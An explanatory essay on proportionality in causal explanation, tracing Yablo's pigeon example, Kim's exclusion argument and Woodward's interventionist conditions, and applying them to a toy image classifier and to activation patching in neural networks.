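# Proportionality in Causal Explanation, from Yablo's Pigeon to the Variables Inside Neural Networks

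## What it means for a variable to explain an output

In the philosophy of causation, proportionality is the requirement that the description of a cause contain neither more nor less detail than the effect depends on. Stephen Yablo proposed it in 1992, in a debate about how a thought or a pain can cause a bodily movement if a brain state is already enough to cause it. James Woodward, Christian List and Peter Menzies, and several philosophers of biology have since made the requirement, or ideas close to it, more precise. Proportionality applies wherever one event has true causal descriptions at several levels of detail. Artificial neural networks are a convenient case because their internal states are numbers that researchers can read and change.

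### One output and four candidate causes

Suppose an image classifier, a network that takes a photograph and outputs a label, labels a photograph "stop sign". The network is made of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers from the list before it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, write this as a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), where a⁽⁰⁾ is the input, a⁽ˡ⁾ is the list that layer l computes, and the last list is the output. Each number a layer computes is an activation, the output of one unit, and a layer's activations together form a vector.

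Suppose further that one middle layer has 512 units and that the later layers use it in a very simple way. They multiply the activation of unit 12 by 0.6 and that of unit 40 by 0.8, add the results, and output "stop sign" whenever the sum exceeds 2. The sum rises with how clearly the photograph shows a red octagon. Here unit 12 has activation 3 and unit 40 has activation 4, so the sum is 1.8 + 3.2 = 5. (No real classifier is this tidy.)

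The sum is a feature, meaning a property of the input that the network represents in its activations, here along a direction in the space of possible vectors. Researchers define the term differently. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, reserve it for properties that people can interpret, such as edges, textures and shapes in vision models. Joshi and colleagues call any subspace of a layer's representation a feature, and treat whether people can interpret it as a separate empirical question.

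Four descriptions of the middle layer now compete to explain the label.

| Candidate cause | Its state for this photograph | A change that removes the label |
|---|---|---|
| Exact activation vector | All 512 activations, including 3 for unit 12 and 4 for unit 40 | Substitute the vector that a photograph of a tree produces |
| One unit | Unit 40 has activation 4 | Set unit 40 to 0, so that the sum falls to 1.8 |
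| Octagon feature | The sum is 5 | Lower the sum to 1 |
| Yes-or-no summary | The sum exceeds 2 | Bring the sum to 2 or below |

Each candidate passes an ordinary test for a cause, because some change to it changes the label, but they are not equally good explanations. The vector includes 510 activations that have no bearing on the label. Unit 40 is only part of the explanation, and its exact activation is more specific than it needs to be. If it were 1 instead of 4, the sum would be 2.6 and the label would stay the same. The exact sum is also too specific for explaining the label, although it might be the right level of detail for a different explanandum (the fact to be explained), such as the classifier's numerical confidence in its answer. Ranking these descriptions therefore requires a standard beyond causal relevance.

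The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes a dispute among philosophers of science about how much detail an explanation should include. Carl Craver holds that a description of a mechanism is deficient if it leaves out relevant detail. He counts the Hodgkin–Huxley model of the nerve impulse as a mere sketch because it assigns a role to channels in the cell membrane without specifying how their molecules open and close them. Michael Strevens instead removes detail. To explain why a window shattered, he starts with every physical influence on the event and discards or weakens whatever is unnecessary for deriving that it shattered, including details that affect only how the glass broke. Without a further limit, this procedure would favour "a rock or a sonic boom struck it" over "a rock struck it", because the less specific claim is still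 enough to derive the shattering. Strevens therefore requires that the processes grouped under one cause be physically similar.

### Variables and levels of description

A variable is a quantity or feature that takes exactly one of several values on each occasion. The octagon feature and the summary are both variables, the first with numerical values and the second with the values yes and no. Much of the philosophical literature is written in terms of properties and their instances instead, with its own vocabulary for differences in detail.

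A determinable is a general property, and a determinate is a more specific way of having it. Red is a determinate of colour and a determinable of scarlet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Determinables and Determinates* gives Yablo's necessary condition that P is a determinate of Q only if anything with P must have Q, while something could have Q and lack P. The condition is not sufficient, because being red and round meets it with respect to being red, yet roundness is an additional property rather than a more specific way of being red.

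In the classifier, a sum of 5 is a specific way of exceeding 2, much as scarlet is a specific way of being red. The activation of unit 40 looks more like one conjunct in a long conjunction that specifies the whole vector. Results about determinables may therefore apply to the summary but not to the unit.

The feature also supervenes on the vector. One set of properties supervenes on another when there can be, in David Lewis's words, "no difference of one sort without differences of another sort" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind*). The same encyclopedia's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of a Mona Lisa printed by a dot-matrix printer, where the picture cannot change unless some dots do. Likewise, two identical vectors cannot yield different sums.

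The converse does not hold, because activations of 5 and 2.5 in units 12 and 40 also give a sum of 5, as do countless other pairs. Philosophers call this multiple realization, and they call the lower-level state present on a given occasion the realizer. Their standard example is pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003) explains that a human and an octopus might both be in pain despite having very different nervous systems. If many different physical states can realize pain, pain is not identical with any one of them.

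### Testing a cause by overwriting activations

A causal claim implies counterfactuals, which are statements about what would have happened in other circumstances, such as "had the sum been 1, the label would have been different." The usual test of a counterfactual is an intervention, which sets a variable from outside without changing the effect by any other route. Millière and Buckner adopt Woodward's account of causation, in which X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or its probability, with all other variables held fixed.

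Reading a feature off the activations is not a test of this kind. Researchers often train a small extra classifier, called a probe, to predict some property of the input from a layer's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but later layers may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent it.

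The simplest intervention in practice is ablation, in which a researcher disables one or more units and observes the effect on the output. The results are hard to interpret because a single unit often contributes to several features, and ablating it disturbs all of them. Activation patching is more selective. In Millière and Buckner's example, the researcher runs a language model on "The capital of France is", which it completes with "Paris", and stores the activations. The researcher then runs the model on the same prompt for Germany, which it normally completes with "Berlin", but overwrites one component's activations with the stored ones. If the output moves towards "Paris", that component carries information that helps produce the answer.

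The same procedure works on the classifier. Suppose both units have activation 0 for the photograph of a tree. Patching in the stored 4 for unit 40 raises the sum to 3.2, and the label becomes "stop sign". Patching in the stored 3 for unit 12 raises it only to 1.8, and the label doesn't change. But patching the whole vector would also restore the "stop sign" label, and so would setting the sum to 5 with any combination of the two units. A successful patch therefore identifies a place where intervention works, but doesn't determine how to describe the cause there.

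Joshi and colleagues separate three questions that researchers often conflate, using the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. The first is whether certain activations correlate with refusal. The second is whether setting those activations to a new value changes how often the model refuses. The third is what change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt with which it wrongly complied. Evidence that answers an earlier question does not settle a later one. Even if an edit clearly changes how often the model refuses under the conditions tested, the edited component may not be *the* mechanism of refusal, and the effect may not carry over to new kinds of prompt.

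Lowering the sum from 5 to 1 requires changing the vector, for example by reducing unit 12 from 3 to 0.6 and unit 40 from 4 to 0.8, or by setting them to 1 and 0.5. If "all other variables held fixed" included the vector, no intervention on the feature would be possible, and the feature could never count as a cause. Woodward (2022), in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, rejects the demand to hold a variable's realizer fixed because it would make every upper-level variable causally inert. An intervention on such a variable changes its realizer at the same time.

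### Kim's exclusion argument

Nonreductive physicalism is the view that physical facts determine mental facts, although mental properties are not identical with physical ones. In *Blocking Causal Drainage and Other Maintenance Chores with Mental Causation*, the philosopher Jaegwon Kim (2003) argued from the dependence of higher-level properties on lower-level ones that, on a popular version of this view, mental properties have no causal powers of their own.

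The argument depends on an exclusion principle. In Kim's 2005 version, an event cannot have more than one sufficient cause at a given time unless it is genuinely overdetermined. The standard example of overdetermination is a firing squad in which two bullets strike the victim together and either alone would have been fatal. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri, in *The “Supervenience Argument”*, reconstruct the reasoning roughly as follows.

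1. Suppose that a mental event M causes another mental event, M*.
2. M* supervenes on some physical event P*, so M can bring about M* only by causing P*.
3. M itself supervenes on a physical event P. Since P is enough for M, and M causes P*, P causes P* as well.
4. M and P are distinct, because mental properties are not physical properties.
5. M and P do not overdetermine P*. They are not independent in the way two bullets are, since P cannot occur without M.
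6. By the exclusion principle, M does not cause P*, which contradicts step 2.

Kim responded by denying that M and P are distinct and treating mental causes as physical causes under another description. Anyone who keeps M and P distinct and accepts the other premises has to conclude that mental events cause nothing.

The principle itself is the weak point. Kim once called it "virtually an analytic truth", or nearly true by definition. Morris (2023), in *What’s Wrong With Nonreductive Physicalism?*, cites a counterexample by Steinvör Árnadóttir and Tim Crane in which a hammer resting on soft clay makes a dent and the head of the hammer makes the same dent, yet nobody would call this a firing-squad case. Morris thinks simplicity can still support a more modest principle, that one should not posit additional causes that contribute nothing further. Marras and Yli-Vakkuri instead object to an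 unstated assumption in the argument about when two events are the same event, which they argue may already imply that nonreductive physicalism is false.

### The same argument inside the classifier

The six steps don't rely on anything specific to minds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, exclusion threatens any property that different physical states can realize, including biological and geological ones. Some philosophers take this as a sign that the argument is flawed, while others reply that the causal standing of those properties also needs defending.

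By Kim's principle, the octagon feature does not cause the label "stop sign". With the network's later layers fixed, the middle layer's vector is sufficient for the label. The feature's value is distinct from the vector, since other vectors give the same value, but it is not an independent second cause, because the vector determines it. The same reasoning rules out the yes-or-no summary as a cause.

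Ruling out unit 40 requires a stricter reading of the principle, because the unit's activation is only part of a sufficient cause. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a version that rules out a second sufficient cause from one that rules out any other cause, even a partial one. The stricter version rules out the unit too, though this case looks uncomfortably like that of the hammer and its head. Neither version rules out vectors in other layers, because the principle concerns causes at a single time and the layers operate in sequence. This leaves a chain of exact activation vectors, so an explanation of the label would list 512 numbers, then the next layer's numbers, without mentioning octagons. Millière and Buckner similarly argue that a complete mathematical description of a language model, as an enormous function composed of simpler functions, would not by itself explain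 why the model behaves as it does in a specific context.

The exclusion argument may not stop at the chain of vectors either. A computer stores an activation as a physical state of its hardware, and different hardware can store the same number. Block (2003), in *Do Causal Powers Drain Away?*, argues that exclusion would drain causal power from every level into the one below, down to fundamental physics, and that if physics has no bottom level, there would be no causation anywhere. Block concludes that the exclusion principle must be false, because we know that cancer sometimes causes death even though we don't know whether physics has a bottom level.

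Kim replies, in a passage Block quotes, that a supervening property and its base normally belong to the same object, so the argument does not lead down from large things to small ones. Even if this stops the argument from ruling out activation vectors as causes in favor of transistors, it does not stop it from ruling out the feature in favor of the vector, since both are properties of one layer at one moment.

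Much of the work on proportionality began as an attempt to block this conclusion without denying that the lower-level state is sufficient for the effect. List and Menzies (2008), in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, treat causes as difference-makers and argue that whether the lower-level property excludes the higher one varies from case to case. Yablo had earlier answered that determinables and their determinates do not compete for causal influence, which he considered a truism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If the relation between the feature and its realizers is similar enough to that between red and scarlet, the feature can be causally relevant alongside the vector. But the summary can be too, so this answer does not narrow the list of candidates. To choose among them, Yablo needed the further requirement of proportionality,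 which he explained with a pigeon trained to peck at red things.

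## Yablo's requirement and the pigeon trained to peck at red

Sophie is a pigeon that has learned to peck only at red things. She sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The triangle is both scarlet and red, so there are at least two true descriptions of the cause. Yablo used the case in "Mental Causation" (1992) to attack the exclusion principle and to explain why one description of a cause can be better than another.

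The triangle was scarlet, and that was enough to make Sophie peck. If a sufficient cause always excluded other properties, its redness would have been irrelevant, even though red is what Sophie had learned to respond to. Harbecke (2013), in *Mental Causation and the New Compatibilism*, quotes Yablo's conclusion that this exclusion principle does not apply to determinables and their determinates, "for we know that they are not causal rivals".

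Both properties therefore remain candidates, but red is still the better description. A crimson triangle would also have made Sophie peck, so "scarlet" includes detail that the peck did not depend on. "Coloured" is too general, because a blue triangle would not have made her peck.

### The two-part condition

Yablo tests this with counterfactuals in which one property is present without the other. In his definition, x screens off y from an effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. Red screens off scarlet from Sophie's peck, because she would have pecked at a red triangle that was not scarlet, but coloured does not screen off red, because she would not have pecked at a coloured triangle that was not red.

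The wording "had the triangle been red without being scarlet" matters because it keeps the triangle some other shade of red, such as crimson. "Had the triangle not been scarlet" would also allow it to be blue or missing altogether.

A cause should be enough for its effect, so that nothing more was needed. It should therefore screen off its own determinates. The effect should also require the cause, so that nothing less would have done, which means that no determinable of the cause should screen it off. For determinables and determinates, the principle that Yablo states in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations* (2001) comes to this:

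c causes e only if (i) no determinable of c screens off c from e, and (ii) c screens off each of its determinates from e.

For any two properties related in this way, we can tell which one fails from a single counterfactual. Nothing can be scarlet without being red, so we only need to ask whether the effect would still have occurred if the object had been red but not scarlet. If so, scarlet is too specific and fails condition (i). If not, red is too general and fails condition (ii).

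McDonnell (2017), in *Causal Exclusion and the Limits of Proportionality*, describes another pigeon, Alice, who pecks only at scarlet things. The table shows how the test applies to both birds after each has pecked at a scarlet target.

| Counterfactual target | Sophie | Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Red but not scarlet, such as crimson | Would peck, so scarlet fails | Would not peck, so red fails |
| Coloured but not red, such as blue | Would not peck, so coloured fails | Would not peck, so coloured fails |

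Red meets Yablo's requirement as the cause of Sophie's pecking, and scarlet meets it for Alice's, assuming that neither bird distinguishes finer shades within its preferred colour. The two birds might peck at the same card in exactly the same way. Different colours meet the requirement only because the birds would have responded differently to other cards, so studying the actual peck can't show which colour meets it.

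### Events and their parts

Yablo's theory is mainly about events, and it depends on an account of what makes two events different. "Cause and Essence", also from 1992, includes the example of a bolt that snaps suddenly. The snapping and the sudden snapping happen at the same place and time, but Yablo counts them as two events because the snapping could have been gradual and the sudden snapping could not.

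Suppose a bolt snaps suddenly and a platform falls, but the platform would have stayed up if the bolt had given way gradually. Then the snapping does not screen off the sudden snapping from the fall, and the sudden snapping is the better candidate for the cause. If the platform would have fallen either way, the suddenness is unnecessary detail, and the snapping is the better candidate.

Harbecke reconstructs the underlying account in terms of essences. An event's essence is, roughly, the set of properties without which it could not have occurred. Suppose two events both have the properties F, G, H and I, but the first has the essence {F, G, H} and the second {F, G}. The second could have occurred without H, so it occurs in more possible worlds. Yablo says that the first event, which has the richer essence, determines the second, much as scarlet determines red.

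On this account, an event's essence cannot include the property of being identical to that very event, or any property that concerns what would have happened in other circumstances. Yablo calls the remaining properties categorical and requires an event to have the same ones as any event it determines. The snapping and the sudden snapping therefore have the same categorical properties, but differ in which of these are essential to them.

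Yablo conjectures that mental events stand in the same relation to physical events. A headache and the neural event underlying it occur together, but the headache could have occurred with different neural activity. If the person would still have winced in that case, the headache screens off the neural event from the wince. The headache is then more proportional to the wince than the neural event is, which gives Yablo a reply to someone who accepts that the two aren't rivals but would rather count only the neural event as the cause, for the sake of simplicity.

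The 2001 paper, like *The Seven Habits of Highly Effective Thinkers* from the year before, puts the same idea in terms of parts. A hand is part of a body in the ordinary, extensive sense. Yablo adds an intensive sense, in which A is part of B if B is what remains when A is restricted to certain possible worlds. In this sense, Socrates' drinking the hemlock is part of his guzzling it, because the guzzling occurs only in the worlds where he drinks in a particular way. The more general event is therefore part of the more specific one.

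Intensive parts include the conjuncts of a conjunction as well as determinables. Yablo's example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at patches that are both red and round. A patch's redness is part of its being red and round, and nobody would call the redness irrelevant just because the combination was sufficient. The general form of the principle is therefore that c causes e only if no part of c screens c off and c screens off everything it is part of.

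### Why other rivals do not count

The restriction to parts and wholes protects beliefs and desires. Many philosophers think what a person wants depends partly on their surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's thought experiment, each of us has a duplicate on Twin Earth, where a different liquid plays the role of water. Yablo wants water and reaches out a hand. His duplicate, who is internally just like him, wants the other liquid and reaches out in the same way.

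The internal state they share therefore screens off the desire for water. Had Yablo been in that state without wanting water, he would still have reached. If being screened off by any rival were enough to rule out a cause, wanting water would never cause anyone to reach for it.

Yablo replies that the internal state can eliminate the desire only if the state is part of the desire. Some desires may be "thick", with so much internal detail that they include the shared state, and these fail the test. A "thin" desire has little internal detail and leaves open which internal state the person is in, so the shared state is not part of it. To eliminate thin desires, an objector would need a much stronger principle, which Yablo calls superproportionality: c causes e only if no other candidate cause screens off c, and c screens off every other candidate.

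Yablo's best argument against superproportionality comes from Bertrand Russell. Suppose that c causes a later event e by way of an intermediate event d. Given d, it makes no difference to e whether c occurred, so d screens off c. c is also not enough for e without d. Superproportionality therefore implies that c is not a cause of e. The same reasoning applies however short the interval between c and e, so superproportionality also implies that no cause can precede its effect. Russell thought arguments like this discredited the notion of cause altogether, but Yablo thinks they discredit superproportionality instead.

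He also calculates how often the stronger principle would leave no cause at all. Suppose there are n candidates and, for any two of them, an even chance that one screens off the other. To survive a given rival, a candidate must screen off that rival and avoid being screened off in return, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. The probability of surviving all n − 1 rivals is (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹. The probability that every candidate fails is then

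(1 − (1/4)ⁿ⁻¹)ⁿ.

Even odds are the most generous assumption. If the chance of screening off is p, the chance of surviving one rival is p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 1/2.

The formula treats the elimination of one candidate as independent of the elimination of another. Yablo admits in a note that this isn't strictly true but considers the result close enough. A survivor has to screen off all the others, so at most one candidate can survive, and the exact probability that one does is n(1/4)ⁿ⁻¹.

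| Number of candidates | All eliminated, by Yablo's formula | All eliminated, exact figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56% | 50% |
| 3 | 82% | 81% |
| 4 | 94% | 94% |
| 5 | 98% | 98% |

These percentages show how demanding the principle is, but they do not estimate how often it would fail in practice, because real candidates do not screen each other off at random. Yablo notes that when only determinables and determinates can eliminate each other, total elimination is impossible with fewer than four candidates and rare with more. He writes that ordinary proportionality "keeps ci alive until something better comes along", where ci is any candidate, while superproportionality lets worse candidates eliminate better ones.

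### Whether an overly specific cause is still a cause

Taken literally, "c causes e only if" states a necessary condition, which implies that the scarlet of the triangle did not cause Sophie to peck. Yablo may not have held this view in 1992. Woodward has read "Mental Causation" as allowing a causal claim to be true even if it isn't proportional. But in a later blog post, *Proportionality* (2021), Woodward reports that Yablo counts the claim about red as true and the claim about scarlet as false.

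Yablo distinguishes being causally relevant to an effect from being its cause. According to Coleman (2025), in *Determining the Mental-to-Physical Relationship*, Yablo holds that a determinable and its determinates do not compete for causal relevance but do compete to be *the* cause. Scarlet can then be relevant to the peck even though red is the cause. The 2001 paper also uses wording that fits a ranking better than a strict requirement. It says that we want causes to be proportional "as far as possible" and calls the more proportional event "a better candidate for the role of cause".

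On the strict reading, which makes proportionality necessary for causation, many ordinary causal claims are false. McDonnell points out that people say a dog's bark woke a baby even when any sufficiently loud noise would have done so, and that Socrates died from drinking hemlock even though other poisons would also have killed him. McDonnell prefers to treat proportionality as a mark of good causal explanations. But then Yablo can no longer use it to answer Kim, whose argument is about causation, not explanation. Yablo could still claim that determinables and determinates do not compete as causes, but that claim needs its own defence.

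Even as a guide to explanation, the test can favour descriptions that are too general. *Proportionality in Causation, Part II* discusses an example from "Cause and Essence" in which Lucy drops a rock on a sandcastle and destroys it. The propulsion of some object with suitable momentum would be a more proportional cause, but it hardly seems a better explanation than Lucy's dropping the rock. It also leaves out Lucy, which matters to anyone who wants to hold her responsible.

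Disjunctions make the problem worse. Suppose that Sophie would also peck if someone tickled her chin. The situation then has the property that either the target is red or someone tickles her chin. If it had had this property without the target being red, Sophie would still have pecked, so the disjunction screens off red, and by the test red is now too specific.

Yablo later proposed weighing proportionality against naturalness, the degree to which a property marks a real division in the world. Being red would then be a better candidate for the cause than being red or accompanied by a tickle, because the second property's small gain in proportionality would not make up for its artificiality. This gives the intuitive answer, but the counterfactuals no longer decide the matter alone, because someone also has to judge how natural each candidate is and how much that should count.

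### Whether mental states are determinables of brain states

Yablo's reply to Kim seems to need two premises, that determinables and determinates do not compete as causes and that mental properties are determinables of physical ones. Menzies (2006), in *Mental Causation and the Determination Relation*, describes the relation between mental and physical properties more cautiously, as "analogous to, if not identical with" that of determinables to determinates. Much of the criticism of Yablo is about whether an analogy is enough to support his reply.

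In *Determination and mental causation*, Worley (1997) gives what she considers a better account of determination than Yablo's. She examines two common theories of the mind, one that identifies each particular mental event with a physical event and one that treats mental states as dispositions. She argues that mental and physical properties do not meet the requirements for determination on either theory.

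*Crimson brain, red mind* (2008) lists three requirements that the mental–physical relation fails. One is that different determinates of the same determinable must be incompatible. Nothing can be scarlet and bordeaux all over at once, but as Harbecke explains, it seems possible in principle for one person to have two neural bases of the same mental state at the same time.

Another requirement is that no property can be a determinate of more than one determinable. This presumably applies only to determinables at the same level, since scarlet is a determinate of both red and coloured. A single neural state might violate this requirement by realizing two unrelated mental states. The remaining requirement is that determinables and determinates belong to a single series of increasingly narrow classifications, as coloured, red and scarlet do. Mental and physical properties seem to belong to different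 systems of classification.

Coleman describes a further objection, that a particular pain is already completely specific as a pain, so no neural detail could make it more specific. Some philosophers say the same of the most exact shades of colour, which they call super-determinates. Jessica Wilson replies on Yablo's behalf that a property can be specific in some dimensions and unspecific in others. For example, a colour's brightness and saturation can be fixed while its hue is left open. Similarly, a pain's feel could be fixed while its neural details are left open, so two people whose pains felt exactly alike could have different determinates of that pain.

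Wilson argues more broadly that the mental–physical relation need not resemble the relation between colours and their shades in every way, as long as having the physical property is a specific way of having the mental one. This is a fair answer to any single mismatch with colour, but it is less convincing as an answer to all of them together, because the critics dispute whether a neural state is a specific way of being in pain in the relevant sense.

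Harbecke defends Yablo differently, arguing that most of these objections are aimed at a traditional relation between concepts, while Yablo is interested in a metaphysical relation. In Harbecke's example, anything in a certain exact microphysical state must have a temperature of 95° Celsius, although no analysis of the concept of temperature would reveal this. For Yablo, the microphysical state still determines the temperature. On this reading, the pigeon only illustrates how two properties can avoid competing, and Yablo's argument rests on the essences of events.

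With this defence, Yablo no longer has to show that pain is like red, but his proposal loses much of its appeal. The colour case was persuasive because nobody thinks red and scarlet compete as causes. If the mental and the physical are related in a different way, that intuition doesn't automatically carry over. *Crimson brain, red mind* similarly argues that a broader notion of determination may avoid the objections, but that Yablo's view is then no longer a rival to existing theories of how the mental and the physical are related.

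Harbecke himself raises another problem, about the essences of mental events. If the properties in a mental event's essence are mental, the physical event that includes them is partly mental. If they are all physical, it is unclear what makes the event mental. If they are neither, "mental" and "physical" become mere labels.

### Applying the test to activations

A network feature avoids Harbecke's problem because the feature and the activations are both numerical properties of the same layer. But Yablo's condition applies to events and properties that are either present or absent, while a variable can have many values. A researcher using Yablo's version must therefore begin with a family of properties ordered from specific to general. Woodward later restated the requirement for variables.

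For the stop-sign classifier, the family could include the exact activation vector, "the sum is 5", "the sum exceeds 2" and "the sum exceeds 1". Each property in the list implies the next. To test "the sum exceeds 2", the researcher compares it with its neighbours on both sides:

- Set the sum to 3, so that it exceeds 2 without being 5. The label remains "stop sign", so "the sum exceeds 2" screens off "the sum is 5".
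- Set the sum to 1.5, so that it exceeds 1 without exceeding 2. The label disappears, so "the sum exceeds 1" does not screen off "the sum exceeds 2".

The yes-or-no summary passes both tests. It also screens off the exact vector, because a different vector whose sum still exceeds 2 would produce the same label.

The proportional cause changes with the effect being explained, much as it changed between Sophie and Alice. Suppose the effect is the classifier's exact confidence in its answer, which rises steadily with the sum. Then "the sum is 5" is proportional to the effect. "The sum exceeds 2" is too general, because setting the sum to 3 would change the confidence, and the exact vector is too specific, because another vector with the same sum would leave the confidence unchanged.

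On a graded quantity, there is always another cut-off between any two, so no cut-off has a nearest neighbour. For the label "stop sign", a cut-off of 2 is still the only one that meets Yablo's requirement. A lower cut-off includes some sums that do not produce the label, and "the sum exceeds 2" screens off any higher cut-off.

However, the test can give a misleading result if the family omits that cut-off. Suppose a researcher compares "the sum exceeds 1" only with "the sum is 5". The counterfactual is now that the sum exceeds 1 without being 5, which is true of both 4.9 and 1.5. If the smallest change counts as the closest possibility, the sum would be near 4.9 and the label would remain. The test would then select "the sum exceeds 1", although it is too general. The result can only be one of the candidates the researcher includes, and it can also depend on which counterfactual value the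 researcher tries.

The restriction to parts is just as important here as it was for desires. The activations of the classifier's last hidden layer determine the label, whatever happened earlier. If they could compete with the octagon feature, they would screen it off, and no feature in an earlier layer could count as a cause of the output. Yablo's version allows an earlier feature to be a cause because the later activations are not part of that feature.

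The octagon feature and the vector are more loosely related than red and scarlet. A sum of 5 only narrows the range of a single quantity. The exact vector also fixes how much each of the two units contributes and the values of all the unused activations, so having that vector is more like being red and round than like being scarlet.

The vector meets one requirement that neural states seem to fail. A layer has exactly one activation vector for a given input, so two vectors that realize the same sum can never occur together. But the vector also fixes every other feature the layer represents, such as the brightness of the background, so it would have to be a determinate of many unrelated determinables. By the stricter standard, the vector realizes the feature without being a determinate of it. By Wilson's standard, it might still count as a determinate if the unit contributions and the unused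 activations are extra dimensions along which a sum of 5 can be more specific.

Yablo's 2001 test works under either description. It requires only that the feature be an intensive part of the vector, which it is, because the vector fixes the sum but not vice versa. But this looser relation also admits artificial disjunctions. "Either the sum exceeds 2 or someone has overwritten the output with 'stop sign'" is an intensive part of "the sum exceeds 2", and it screens off that property from the label. Requiring strict determination would exclude the disjunction, but it would also prevent any comparison between the feature and the vector.

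## Woodward's versions and the target that is scarlet or cyan

Yablo's condition compares properties that are present or absent, and by itself it does not exclude artificial disjunctions. James Woodward restated proportionality for variables, which can have any number of values, and revised his wording after critics found cases it handled badly. Most of these cases involve the pigeon, but a researcher who overwrites activations can have the same problems.

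### A minimal condition for causation

Woodward treats whether one variable causes another and how much a causal claim explains as separate questions. For causation, Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, sets a deliberately weak condition:

(M*) X causes Y in background circumstances B if and only if some intervention that changed X from one value to another would also change Y from one value to another.

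One such pair of values is enough. Let SCARLET be a variable with the values scarlet and not scarlet, and let PECK have the values peck and not peck. Changing Sophie's target from scarlet to blue would stop her pecking, and blue is one way of being not scarlet. So by (M*), scarlet causes pecking.

Woodward still thinks that the claim about scarlet explains less than the claim about red. He distinguishes two defects in causal claims. A claim can falsely imply a dependence, as the claim that any coloured target makes Sophie peck does, or it can leave out a real one. Read in line with (M*), the claim about scarlet implies nothing false, because it requires only that some change away from scarlet would stop the pecking. But it leaves out that Sophie also pecks at crimson and every other shade of red.

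A stricter condition would make the claim about scarlet false:

(M**) X causes Y in B if and only if there are two values of X such that every intervention changing X from one to the other would change Y in the same way.

SCARLET fails this condition because the instruction "make the target not scarlet" has ambiguous effects. Someone could carry it out with a crimson card or a blue one, and Sophie would peck only at the crimson one. Woodward regards (M*) and (M**) as alternative ways of tidying up causal language, and mostly uses (M*) because (M**) seems to make many ordinary causal claims false. He thinks the choice matters little, since a claim can meet either condition and still omit a great deal.

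### The 2010 condition and the cyan target

In 2010 Woodward had proposed a condition, (P), to measure what the minimal condition leaves out. It requires a systematic pattern of dependence between the values of the cause and those of the effect, and this pattern should come close to an ideal with two clauses:

- (a) The causal claim gives accurate information about the conditions under which the effect would have each of its values.
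- (b) It gives only that information, so different values of the cause always go with different values of the effect.

RED, with the values red and not red, meets both clauses. *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem* (Blanchard 2020) explains why two more specific variables do not. SCARLET, on its usual reading, violates clause (a) because it implies that any change to a colour other than scarlet would stop the pecking. A variable with a separate value for every shade violates clause (b) because a change from scarlet to crimson doesn't affect whether Sophie pecks.

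Woodward abandoned (P) because of a counterexample in Franklin-Hall's *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (2014). She considers a variable with only two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet but not at cyan, so each value corresponds to exactly one value of PECK. The variable meets both clauses of (P), as well as (M*) and (M**), yet it seems a much worse choice than RED.

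Her method works for any effect that depends on something. It pairs the exact state that the cause was in, however detailed, with any other exact state in which the effect would have been different. Suppose a pigeon pecks whenever someone places a mass of at least 20 grams on its back. "It was 30 grams rather than 10" meets (P) just as well as "it was at least 20 grams rather than less".

Activation patching can produce this kind of variable. If a researcher replaces the stop-sign photograph's activation vector with the tree's, the cause has two values, each a list of 512 numbers, and the label changes whenever the vector does. By (P), this explanation is fully proportional, although it gives no information about octagons or about how any third vector would affect the label.

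McDonald, in *The Proportionality of Common Sense Causal Claims*, keeps (P) and restricts the variables instead. A variable's values should be exhaustive, so that it must have at least one of them, and exclusive, so that it can have at most one. Both requirements are relative to the possibilities under consideration. If the chips come from a factory that makes them only in scarlet and cyan, those two values are exhaustive, and the claim that a chip's being scarlet caused the peck is true. If a chip could be any colour, the scarlet-or-cyan variable is unacceptable and does not compete with RED. Likewise, two vectors are exhaustive if the classifier can receive only two photographs, but not if it might receive others.

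McDonald uses this relativity to defend proportionality as a necessary condition for causation. If the only alternative to drinking hemlock is not drinking it, then drinking hemlock is proportional to Socrates' death, and the objection that other poisons would also have killed him does not apply. The drawback is that the same causal claim about the same event can be true relative to one set of alternatives and false relative to another.

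### A function that sends both 3 and 22 to 6

Woodward takes another counterexample from Sober and Shapiro's *Against proportionality*. A numerical variable X determines another, Y, and Y is 6 only when X is 3 or 22. Suppose X is 3, so Y is 6. On a strict reading of proportionality, X's being 3 is too specific to be the cause, because Y would also have been 6 if X had been 22. But it would be absurd to deny that X's being 3 caused Y to be 6.

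Sober and Shapiro attacked the view that proportionality is necessary for causation. Woodward accepts their verdict and thinks the example also counts against clause (b), which concerns explanation. Changing X from 3 to 22 leaves Y at 6, so X would be a defective variable under that clause. Yet the function fully describes how Y depends on X, and a causal relation is not a worse basis for explanation just because two causes have the same effect.

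His replacement for (P) therefore drops the demand for one-to-one matching:

(P*) Suppose several causal claims about an effect E use different variables, and all of them meet a minimal condition such as (M*). Other things being equal, the best claim is the one that most fully represents how E depends on its causes.

(P*) is comparative. The claim about scarlet and cyan fully describes how pecking depends on those two colors, and its omissions show up only in comparison with a variable such as RED. Unlike truth, proportionality is also a matter of degree, since a claim can omit more or less. In Chapter 8 of *Causation with a Human Face*, Woodward (2021) likewise denies that a causal claim must be proportional to be true.

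Finally, the comparison requires a fixed explanandum. RED works well for explaining whether Sophie pecks. But if she also pecked faster at brighter shades, RED would omit most of what determines her speed. Woodward accepts that the choice of explanandum reflects the investigator's interests, and thinks that no theory of explanation can avoid this.

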